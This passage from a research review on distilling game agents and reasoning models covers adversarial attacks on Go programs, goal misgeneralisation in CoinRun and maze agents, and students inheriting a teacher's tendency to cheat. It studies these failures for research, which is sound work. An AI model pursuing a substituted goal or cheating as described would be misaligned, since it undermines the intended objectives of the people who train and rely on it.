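These programs share an architecture, a reliance on self-play, and a policy that copies a search, and any of these could explain their common weakness. The vision transformer trained only on its own games and was still vulnerable, so convolution is not a necessary cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only against its equal may never learn to punish a mistake that both sides make.

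But self-play isn't necessary for this weakness either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million human games, without self-play. Using 24 games from Wang and colleagues' adversary, they measured an attack probability of 70 per cent for a convolutional network and 24 per cent for one that also had transformer layers. Architecture therefore seems to affect how severe the weakness is. Human games and self-play may both contain too few captured rings to learn from, which would explain why networks trained on either have trouble.

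Copying is harder to rule out, because all these networks learned their moves by imitating either a search or people, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. KataGo's misplaced confidence is in its estimate of who will win, which it learns from game results, not from the search's choice of moves.

The closest direct measurement of the effect of copying comes from poker. A strategy's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent could win against it than against a perfect strategy. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) describes an algorithm that produces a series of strategies whose average approaches an unexploitable one, then trains a separate network to copy that average. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) skips the copying step by keeping the earlier networks and drawing one at random for play, and this version was less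 exploitable. Poker may be unusually sensitive to copying errors, because a good player has to mix bets and folds in the right proportions, while an Atari agent mostly needs to pick the best action.

A similar test in Go could start with a frozen KataGo network, without search, as the teacher. Researchers would distil it into several new networks, some of the same design and some of another. Half would train on the teacher's games and the rest on their own. The test would also need control networks trained by separate self-play and about as strong as the students in ordinary games. Matching strength matters because Wang and colleagues found that an adversary trained against a late version of KataGo transferred poorly to a much earlier one.

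The researchers would first run the teacher's adversary, unchanged, against every network. If it beat the students more often than it beat the controls, distillation would have passed on the teacher's particular weaknesses. They would then train a new adversary against each network, including the teacher, using the same amount of computing power for each. If the students were easier to beat than the teacher in this second test, distillation would have added new weaknesses, even if the old adversary had failed against the students.

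## Does a student pursue its teacher's goal?

A student can pursue its teacher's goal, at least when it trains on examples in which the goal's location varies, but researchers have rarely checked whether students do. They have often measured how well students play, and in chess they have found signs of planning inside a student's network. But a student that plays well and plans ahead could still aim for a different outcome from its teacher once circumstances change.

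### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to collect a coin. In the original version, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the character starts at the far left of every level and the coin is at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward.

Suppose one agent seeks the coin and another just runs right while dodging obstacles. On these levels they take the same actions and get the same score, so recordings of the two look alike. A student trained on either recording could learn either goal.

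Distillation doesn't remove the ambiguity if the two agents also give the same action probabilities on every screen. Student-driven training doesn't help either, because the coin is at the right-hand end in the student's games too. In practice, the teacher's probabilities might contain a hint, like the one that let Hinton and colleagues' student recognise threes it had never seen. For example, a coin-seeking teacher might be slightly less likely to jump as it nears the coin. But a student could match nearly all of the teacher's behaviour by running right, which is probably easier to learn than seeking the coin.

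In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested what goal agents learn from reward. They used PPO to train agents on 100,000 video game levels where the agent had to reach a coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but earns little reward because it acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers intended. If an agent earned little reward because it ran into the first monster, that would be a failure of capability instead.

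The coin may still have had some influence, because the trained agents missed it less often than they would have if they couldn't see it. Agents were much less likely to run past the coin when just 2 per cent of the training levels had it in a random place. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it anywhere.

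In other games, agents needed more varied training to learn the intended goal, or learned a different substitute for it. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They still relied on the location when the cheese was spread over a small area around the corner during training, and stopped only when that area was quite large. In another game, agents were rewarded for opening chests, and each chest required a key. They trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of the keys.

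### Two aims in one teacher

A PPO agent has an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates the return. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different things in CoinRun. The critic gave high values near the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there, and the highest just before the end wall. They then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been steering toward the states with the highest critic values, the agent would have stayed at the wall, but it ran through all 114 times it got there.

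This could matter for distillation. A student that copied the probabilities of the teacher's actor would probably run through the wall as well. One that copied the value estimates of the teacher's critic, and chose the move that led to the highest value, might stop in front of it. On ordinary levels, both students would collect the coin.

Langosco and colleagues' agents had no teacher, so these are only predictions. A direct test would distil two teachers, one that runs right and one that seeks the coin, using only ordinary levels, and then move the coin. If both students ran right, the training levels would have determined their goal more than the teacher did. Repeating the test with a few moved-coin levels in the students' training would show how much variety they need. These extra levels might not need rewards, since *CoinRun* (2023) claims that an agent generalised correctly when it kept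 learning on levels with moved coins but received no reward information there.

### A car that never brakes

A student can also copy the right actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model trained to imitate a driver from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian is in the way.

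Suppose that in every hundred frames of the recordings, the driver brakes for ten in a row, and that the light shows whether the driver braked in the previous frame. A clone that brakes whenever the light is on is wrong on the first frame of braking and on the first frame afterwards, so it is right 98 per cent of the time. But when it drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so the clone never brakes and the light never comes on.

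To test for this effect, de Haan and colleagues cloned agents on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. The teachers had learned by reinforcement learning, so the results are evidence about actual students. Some clones received the teacher's previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The others had the same network design and learned from the same recordings, but without this information. Both groups predicted the teacher's actions almost perfectly on recordings they hadn't trained on. But the clones with the extra input needed many more recordings to play as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they played worse than the others even though they predicted the teacher's actions better.

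Another research group had seen the same pattern in simulated driving. A clone that also received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy first splits the input into separate factors, such as the position of the ball or the number in the corner. Training hides a random selection of these factors each time, so a single network learns to act on any subset of them. To find the subset that works best, the researchers can have the network play using different subsets and compare the returns, or query the teacher for its action in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. Thirty factors have about a billion subsets, so the method estimates a weight for each factor instead of trying every subset.

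Comparing returns worked well. After tens of episodes, the clones in the two control tasks performed almost as well as clones without the extra input. In Pong and UpNDown, they matched comparable clones without it. Asking the teacher helped in the control tasks but not in the Atari games. The researchers think it didn't help there because agreement with the teacher is an imperfect substitute for reward. They had planted the misleading cue themselves, and the method worked less well when they mixed the input factors together. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) later addressed clones that repeat the previous action, and *GABRIL* (2025) used records of where people look.

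Causal confusion of this kind mostly makes a clone less skilled. The car that never brakes isn't competently pursuing some other goal. Student-driven distillation should fix this, because the teacher's action would be to brake for a pedestrian even with the light off. But neither student-driven distillation nor comparing returns would show which goal a CoinRun student has learned. On ordinary levels the coin is at the end wall, so a network that responds only to the coin would earn the same return as one that responds only to the wall. Distinguishing them requires testing the student on levels where the coin has been moved.

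### A chess player without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained transformers to play chess without searching through future moves. The teacher was Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, which does search. People designed Stockfish's search, and its evaluation network learned from an earlier version of the engine rather than by reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows how well a network can copy a planner, but not how well it can copy an agent that learned from reward.

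Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This gave 15.3 billion labels and would have taken one processor 8,864 days. Each label is an estimated chance of winning, calculated from Stockfish's score c in hundredths of a pawn:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368c))

A one-pawn advantage gives 59 per cent, and a three-pawn advantage gives 75 per cent. The researchers divided the scale into 128 equal bins and trained the student to predict the bin for each move. To play, the student evaluates every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected value.

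Copying the teacher's values worked worse than copying its best action in Rusu and colleagues' Atari experiments, but better in Ruoss and colleagues' chess experiments. With 40 million training examples each, a chess student trained on move values was about 250 Elo points stronger than one trained on Stockfish's best moves. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on the teacher's full distribution over moves would close most of this gap.

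The table compares the students with their teacher and with two engines that learned through self-play. AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine based on AlphaZero.

| Player | Searches during play? | Elo rating in a tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million parameters | No | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Student, 136 million parameters | No | 2,259 | 94.5% |
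| Student, 270 million parameters | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |

The largest student was 412 rating points behind its teacher, so it would score about 9 per cent in games between them, counting a draw as half a win. Memorisation can't explain its strength, since only 1.3 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess.

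The students coped less well with unusual positions. In Fischer random chess, which starts with the back-rank pieces shuffled, the smallest student's rating against bots was 1,539, compared with 2,054 in ordinary chess. The goal is still checkmate, so the lower rating looks like a lack of robustness rather than a different aim. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a similar student of Stockfish 17 that can choose a move in any position.

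### Won games left unfinished

The student sometimes fails to finish a game that it has almost won. In one game against a person, the smallest student could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a move that led to checkmate in five. One such delay does no harm, but the student may switch to another plan on its next move, and if the game goes on long enough, it may draw or blunder and lose.

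One cause is the labels. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves instead of a score, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded every such case as 100 per cent, so checkmate in three moves has the same label as checkmate in twenty. By the formula, advantages above about 13 pawns also fall in the top bin. Even if a student predicted every label perfectly, its predictions would not favour the faster win.

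The student also has almost no memory of the game, because its input describes the current position but not the moves that led to it. It can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which would make the game a draw, and it can't remember a plan it started earlier and continue it. Stockfish receives the earlier moves, so it doesn't have this limitation.

Ruoss and colleagues write that solving either problem requires some access to the game's history. This is true of repetition but seems too strong for unfinished wins. A player that always chooses the fastest checkmate needs no memory, because each move brings the checkmate closer. Labels that included the number of moves to checkmate could teach even a student without memory to make progress, though it might not learn to predict that number accurately. Memory would still help by letting the student stick to one of several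 equally valued plans.

The unfinished wins are therefore weak evidence that the student has lost the goal of winning. It learned its teacher's estimates of the chance of winning and acts on them. But an estimate of 100 per cent applies when a player like Stockfish finishes the game, and the student has to finish it alone. To separate the explanations, researchers could train four students, one for each combination of including or omitting earlier positions in the input and the number of moves to checkmate in the labels. If the student given both still played aimlessly in won positions, it would be more plausible that it does not pursue the win.

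Ruoss and colleagues' solution was to have Stockfish, the teacher, pick one of the student's five best moves when the student rates them all above 99 per cent and Stockfish agrees. The student's Lichess ratings therefore seem to include some help in exactly the positions where its pursuit of a win is in doubt. Even with this help, the largest student was rated only 2,299 against bots, almost 600 points lower than against people. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that people tend to resign in hopeless positions, while bots play on, so the student has to finish the game.

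### Looking ahead inside the network

A network that copies a search could learn to recognise good moves by how they look, or to work out some of their consequences. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for the second ability in a policy network from Leela Chess Zero. It had learned from the search results of an earlier Leela model, so it is a student of a search, like AlphaGo Zero's network.

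The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a smaller one didn't. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. They changed each position slightly so that the network preferred a different first move. Then they ran the network on the original position but replaced its internal activity for one square with the activity from the changed position. If this makes the network less likely to choose the right move, its choice depends on the information stored at that square.

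Replacing the network's activity at the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, which were expected to matter, the most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. A simple model could also predict the second move's destination from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

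This is good evidence that the network uses future moves to choose the current one in hard puzzles that it solves. It is less clear how often it does so in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead, so a network may find a move by looking ahead and still play another.

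Look-ahead can serve more than one goal, as can the maze memory that Schmitt and colleagues' student acquired by matching actions. A network that planned to checkmate the opponent and one that planned to capture as many pieces as possible would choose the same move in many puzzles. To tell them apart, researchers would need positions in which capturing a piece lets the opponent's king escape.

### Measuring goal-directedness

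MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a way to measure how strongly an agent's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing a particular goal. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares how well two assumptions predict the agent's actions. One is that the agent acts at random, and the other is that it pursues the goal with some degree of consistency:

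MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a) − log(1/n))]

Here a is the action the agent takes, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all the agent's decisions. π_β is a policy that favours actions leading to the goal, and the further β is from zero, the more strongly it favours them. The calculation uses the β for which π_β best predicts what the agent does.

In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction is an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. A random guess gives −0.69, and the mouse's MEG for cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

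In tests on a small grid world, the measure fell towards zero as the agent's moves became more random. Enlarging the goal area also lowered the measure, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

The measure depends on the conditions in which the agent acts, which is a serious limitation for comparing a student with its teacher. Suppose a teacher always goes to the cheese and its student always goes right. Their scores would be:

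| Mouse | Cheese always on the right: MEG for cheese | Cheese always on the right: MEG for going right | Cheese on either side: MEG for cheese | Cheese on either side: MEG for going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Student, goes right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

While the cheese stays on the right, the measure can't distinguish between the two mice or the two goals. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and leave separating true goals from spurious ones to future work. Langosco and colleagues used a different measure, which estimates the probability that a policy is pursuing some goal. In a grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old position scored above 99.9 per cent, and one that had only memorised a route scored 7 per cent. This measure separates a misplaced goal from a lack of skill, but again only after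 the researchers change the conditions.

Of the student experiments described so far, Laskin and colleagues' Dark Room comes closest to such a test, because the goal was in a different place in each room. After training on many goal positions, their students learned to reach the goal in new rooms too. The chess students trained and played only under rules where checkmate wins, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they would pursue a different goal if their teacher did.

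## How are reasoning models distilled, and which game-agent method does each technique repeat?

Developers distil reasoning models in two main ways, both of which repeat methods used for game agents. Trace fine-tuning trains the student on text the teacher wrote, which is behaviour cloning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, as in student-driven distillation. Most newer techniques also have a counterpart in games, but the details differ.

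### Trace fine-tuning in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a large reasoning model, R1, with reinforcement learning and then trained six smaller models on its traces. A version of R1 that had finished its first stage of reinforcement learning wrote several answers to each problem, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. They checked many answers with fixed rules, and for some others they used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the answer with a reference solution. They also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because these were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and they added about 200,000 on other subjects, such as writing and translation.

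The students were existing models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each was trained on the 800,000 examples two or three times.

Keeping only correct answers gives the student some of the information a reward would provide. Gato's designers similarly kept only episodes with at least 80 per cent of the expert's return. But DeepSeek's rules for maths check only the final answer, so a trace with two errors that cancel out can pass.

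R1 itself learned from the same examples. DeepSeek returned to the original base model (a model trained only to predict text), fine-tuned it on all 800,000 examples and then continued reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's results therefore include a student as large as its teacher. The process resembles Igl and colleagues' Iterated Relearning, in which a fresh network copies the current agent and then replaces it. The table gives scores in per cent on two mathematics tests (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and a programming test (LiveCodeBench).

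| Test | Model that wrote the traces | Full-size student | 32-billion-parameter student | Same 32-billion base, reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.7 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.5 | 64.6 | 57.2 | 40.2 |

The full-size student roughly matched its teacher. Its lead on AIME was equivalent to little more than one of the test's 30 problems. The 32-billion-parameter student came within two points of the teacher in mathematics but was about six points behind in programming and nine in science, perhaps because the science questions require more knowledge than a smaller model holds.

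### Was copying better than reinforcement learning?

For the last column, Guo and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, for over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The model made more than five million attempts (16 at each of 32 problems per step) but still finished 26 points behind the distilled student on AIME. Moniz and colleagues had found the same pattern in Space Invaders, where their small network scored higher with a teacher than without one.

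This is good evidence that a developer who already has a strong teacher should use it. It doesn't isolate the effect of copying, because the two models also differed in other ways:

- The distilled student's teacher had 671 billion parameters, so its traces may contain knowledge that the smaller model could not have discovered by trial and error.
- The teacher had first been fine-tuned on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. The model trained by reinforcement learning started without any.
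- The distilled student also trained on the 200,000 examples from other subjects, while the other model practised only mathematics, programming and science.
- The comparison leaves out the cost of the teacher. DeepSeek estimates that training R1 and its predecessor R1-Zero and creating the examples took 147,000 GPU hours in total, although not all of this went into the version that wrote the traces.

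A better test of copying would use the 32-billion-parameter model that learned from reward as the teacher and another copy of its base model as the student. If that student also scored about 47 on AIME, the advantage of DeepSeek's student would probably come from its larger teacher.

The comparison also doesn't show how much a student can gain from reinforcement learning after distillation. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an AIME 2024 score of 28.5 for DeepSeek's smallest student, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 51.3 for JustRL-1.5B, the same model after further reinforcement learning.

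### The teacher scores the student's text

DeepSeek's mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, so a student has thousands of opportunities to write something its teacher wouldn't have written. It then has to continue from there, like the racing kart that has drifted to the edge of the track. On-policy distillation addresses this in the same way as DAgger. The student writes an answer, and at each position the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token after the student's text so far. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the loss is

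L = E[Σₜ KL(qₜ‖pₜ)], where KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p)

E is the average over answers the student generates, and t is the position in the answer. This is called reverse KL because the student comes first. Rusu and colleagues trained their Atari students with forward KL, which puts the teacher first.

Suppose the student has just written an intermediate result and there are only two possible next tokens, "Wait" and "So". The teacher gives them 80 and 20 per cent, and the student gives them 25 and 75:

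KL(q‖p) = 0.25 ln(0.25/0.80) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.20) ≈ −0.29 + 0.99 = 0.70

An Atari controller has at most 18 actions, but Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens. Storing a probability for each token at every position of a long answer takes too much memory. *OPRD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that most production systems therefore score only the token the student wrote, using log p − log q as its reward. In the example, the reward is ln(0.20/0.75), or −1.32, for "So" and ln(0.80/0.25), or +1.16, for "Wait". Averaged over the student's own choices, the reward is −0.70, which is the KL divergence with its sign reversed. The shortcut is therefore correct on average, but any single reward can be far from that average. A compromise is to compare the teacher's and student's probabilities for the student's most likely tokens, typically between 4 and 64 of them.

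If the student starts with "So", the teacher scores the next token as a continuation of "So", even though the teacher would rarely have started that way. The usual update leaves out the effect of "So" on the rewards of later tokens. Czarnecki and colleagues found the same omission in student-driven distillation. MiniLLM, an earlier method for language models, corrects it by adding the rewards of all later tokens to each token's own reward, but a sum of thousands of noisy rewards is very noisy.

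### From DAgger to Qwen3

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) traces on-policy distillation to DAgger. In 2024, a paper by Agarwal and others on generalised knowledge distillation (GKD) applied it to language models, using several measures of disagreement between teacher and student. In 2025, Alibaba used it to pass abilities from large Qwen3 models to small ones. That year, the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab popularised the version that scores only the token the student wrote. The developers of MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 have since reported using on-policy distillation.

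The method can improve a student that has already learned from traces. In *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model as the teacher. The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.6 to 35.8.

### When the teacher's scores help

Training can become unstable when teacher and student differ widely. If the student gives a token 10 per cent and the teacher gives it one in a million, the reward is −11.5, about nine times the penalty for "So". A few such tokens can dominate an update. Xing and colleagues therefore apply the usual reward to a token only with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. In the example, this would include every "Wait" but only 27 per cent of the "So" tokens. When a token is excluded, the student learns from the teacher's most likely tokens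 instead. The student also practises continuing answers that the teacher began, much as DAgger can let the teacher take some actions in early rounds. With this method, the student averaged 49.9 on three mathematics tests, compared with 46.8 with ordinary on-policy distillation.

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers for DeepSeek's distilled students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Students improved substantially when the teacher was a model of their own size trained by reinforcement learning, such as JustRL-1.5B. They gained little from DeepSeek's larger distilled models, although these had higher benchmark scores. The teachers trained by reinforcement learning differed most from the student at the start of sentences and at decisions about how to proceed, while the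 larger teachers differed most on technical content such as digits.

Seita and colleagues found that in Atari games, the highest-scoring teacher is often not the best to learn from. But JustRL-1.5B has an advantage as a teacher because it started from the same weights as the student. The student can match it by making the same changes to those weights that reinforcement learning made, whereas the student may be unable to match a larger network.

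Some students need to learn from the teacher's text before on-policy distillation. Hong and colleagues found that on-policy distillation alone could make a weak student's writing worse. It brought substantial gains after enough training on the teacher's text, even though that training had barely improved the student's accuracy on new problems. One likely reason is that on-policy distillation only slightly changes the probability of a token the student almost never writes, so it can strengthen a habit more easily than it can introduce one. DAgger and QDagger also start with the teacher's data.

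Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, tested whether the teacher's scores push the student towards correct answers. At many points in an answer, they had the student continue from each plausible next token and counted how often it reached the correct answer. This took between 45,000 and 200,000 continuations per question. They used the counts to calculate which change to the student's probabilities would most improve its chance of answering correctly, then compared that change with the one distillation would make. Their measure is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

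For Qwen3-1.7B on yes-or-no reading questions, the measure averaged 0.058 in wrong answers and 0.001 in right ones. Distillation therefore seems more useful where the student is failing. Even the higher figure is close to zero, which suggests that much of the disagreement between teacher and student has little to do with success, as when a teacher prefers "4" to "four". Errors in the estimated success rates would also lower the figure. Since no student was trained, the study can't show how much these differences matter after thousands of updates.

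### A student with the answer as its own teacher

In some of these tests, the teacher was the student itself, with a correct solution added to its prompt. This is called self-distillation, and it resembles AlphaGo Zero, where the teacher was the student network combined with a search. Unlike that search, which had to find the good moves, a teacher given the solution may skip the steps needed to find it, like the teacher in the doors game that walked straight to the prize.

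The best form of help also varied between models. Armandpour and colleagues found that giving Qwen3-1.7B a summary of the solution instead of the full text nearly doubled the measure of agreement, but the same change slightly lowered it for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

DeepSeek tried a method closer to AlphaGo's, in which a tree search guided by a value model produced the training answers. Guo and colleagues report that they could not get repeated improvement from it. A text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and the researchers found it hard to train a value model that could judge unfinished answers.

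### Adding a reward or more teachers

Some methods combine the teacher's scores with a reward for a correct answer. Zhang calls them hybrids and includes KDRL (knowledge distillation and reinforcement learning), a 2025 method. These methods are the most similar to kickstarting. Schmitt and colleagues' agents could collect many rewards in an episode, but a language model usually gets one reward for an answer thousands of tokens long, so the teacher provides an even larger share of the feedback. The kickstarting results suggest that the weight given to the teacher's scores should decrease over time, at least when the aim is to surpass the teacher.

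A student can also learn from several specialists, as the multi-game Atari students did. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 this way, and Zhang reports that other developers use the method to merge expert models. An earlier version of the model can also serve as a teacher, so that a new stage of training doesn't erase old skills. Unlike Rusu and colleagues' multi-game students, a language model uses the same output layer for every task and has to infer the task from the prompt, so what it learns from different specialists could interfere more.

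### Matching hidden states

On-policy distillation normally compares only the output probabilities of the student and teacher. Yang and colleagues instead compare hidden states, the numbers a network computes at intermediate layers. The student writes an answer, both networks process it, and training reduces the squared difference between their hidden states at selected layers. Unlike a reward for one sampled token, this difference doesn't depend on which token the student drew.

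In one experiment, JustRL-1.5B taught the model it had been trained from. The hidden-state method scored 2.7 points higher on AIME 2024 than a version that compared 16 tokens at each position, a difference of less than one problem. It was also 1.44 times as fast and used up to 54 per cent less additional memory.

The basic method needs two networks with the same design and compatible starting weights. For other pairs, Yang and colleagues project both networks' hidden states into a small shared space. They found eight directions in which the projected states of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and one with 1.7 billion had a cosine similarity of 0.95. The smaller model's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, so this result provides little evidence about the rest of its processing.

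They describe their method as the first to apply on-policy distillation to hidden states. This claim can be true only for language models, because Parisotto and colleagues did much the same for game agents in 2015 with feature regression. Both groups judged their method by the student's scores, which can't show whether the student reasons like its teacher.

### Copying only what reinforcement learning changed

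Ordinary distillation can make a student worse if it is already better than its teacher. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter student started at 56.7 on AIME 2024, while its teacher, JustRL-1.5B, scored 51.3. On-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50.

Their alternative, Direct On-Policy Distillation, compares the teacher with its own earlier version. A token earns a positive reward if reinforcement learning made it more likely in the teacher, and a negative one if it made it less likely. A penalty keeps the student close to its starting policy. In the ideal case, training ends at

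q_new ∝ q_start × (p_after / p_before)^(1/α)

where p_before and p_after are the teacher's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning, and α is the weight of the penalty. Suppose reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability of "Wait" from 10 to 30 per cent, and a student starts at 50 per cent. Ordinary distillation would pull the student down to 30. With α at 1, the new method would raise it to 79, because it copies the direction of the change.

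The 7-billion-parameter student rose to 63.1 with this method. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 48.3 to 58.3 in about four hours on eight GPUs, or 32 GPU hours. Feng and colleagues write that another project needed 32 GPUs for at least a week to get a similar result by training the same model directly with reinforcement learning. The 32 GPU hours don't include training the teacher. But with equal numbers of reinforcement learning steps, training the small model and transferring the change to the 7-billion-parameter model still gave a better score, with less computing, than training the larger model directly.

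*On-Policy Delta Distillation* (Heo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward but compares the teacher with its base model, so the difference covers all the teacher's later training. One demonstration scores a deliberately wrong solution in which water cooled to −5°C turns into steam. The usual reward for "into steam" was positive, while the new reward was negative. The usual reward can favour a mistake whenever the student gives it an even lower probability than the teacher does. The new reward avoids this problem by leaving out the student's probabilities, although the full method uses both rewards.

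### The counterparts side by side

None of the game experiments described earlier transferred only the change in a teacher. The closest method is Czarnecki and colleagues' use of the teacher's estimated return as an extra reward, because it also turns the teacher's knowledge into a reward instead of a policy to copy.

| Technique for language models | Closest method for game agents | Important difference |
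|---|---|---|
| Trace fine-tuning | Behaviour cloning on filtered recordings, as in Gato | The student has already learned from a large amount of human text |
| On-policy distillation | Student-driven distillation, as in DAgger and Actor-Mimic | The teacher often scores one token out of about 151,000, instead of every action |
| Trace fine-tuning, then on-policy distillation | DAgger and QDagger | A weak student may write incoherent text without the first stage |
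| Self-distillation | AlphaGo Zero's search as teacher | The teacher is given the solution instead of searching for it |
| Distillation with reward (KDRL) | Kickstarting | The reward usually comes once, at the end of a long answer |
| Several specialist teachers (Nemotron-Cascade 2) | Multi-game Atari students | The student infers the task from the prompt |
| Matching hidden states (OPRD) | Feature regression in Actor-Mimic | The basic version needs two networks of the same design |
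| Direct On-Policy Distillation | Teacher's estimated return as reward | The reward comes from the change between two versions of the teacher |

### The order of training

AlphaGo learned first by imitating human games and then from reward. DeepSeek trained R1 in the same order, and then repeated both stages. The model scored 59.0 on AIME 2024 after the first round of imitation and 74.0 after the first round of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero skipped imitation, as AlphaGo Zero did, and reached 77.9. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights, R1-Zero started from a model trained on human text.

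AlphaGo learned by imitation and then from reward, an order that therefore resembles how developers train a reasoning teacher rather than its students. DeepSeek's distilled students finished their training by imitating a network that had already learned through reinforcement learning. The Atari students are a closer precedent for them because they also copied a network that had already learned from reward. JustRL-1.5B is a mixed case because it followed AlphaGo's order, but the traces it imitated came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

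## Do distilled reasoning models inherit their teachers' robustness and aims?

A distilled reasoning model can match its teacher on subjects outside its training if it is capable enough to learn from the teacher and is trained on enough of the teacher's outputs. It can also pick up a disposition, such as a tendency to cheat, even from data unrelated to cheating. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether a student inherits an aim that its teacher acquired through reinforcement learning.

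In games, agents trained to imitate recordings of expert play did worse than their teachers on new levels, though more varied recordings helped. If language models follow the same pattern, fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning traces should produce students that do well on familiar problems but less well on unfamiliar ones.

### When the rules change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that handles text and images. In one task, the model had to use the values of four playing cards to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In another task, the model learned to navigate a city with compass directions, then had to use directions such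 as "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

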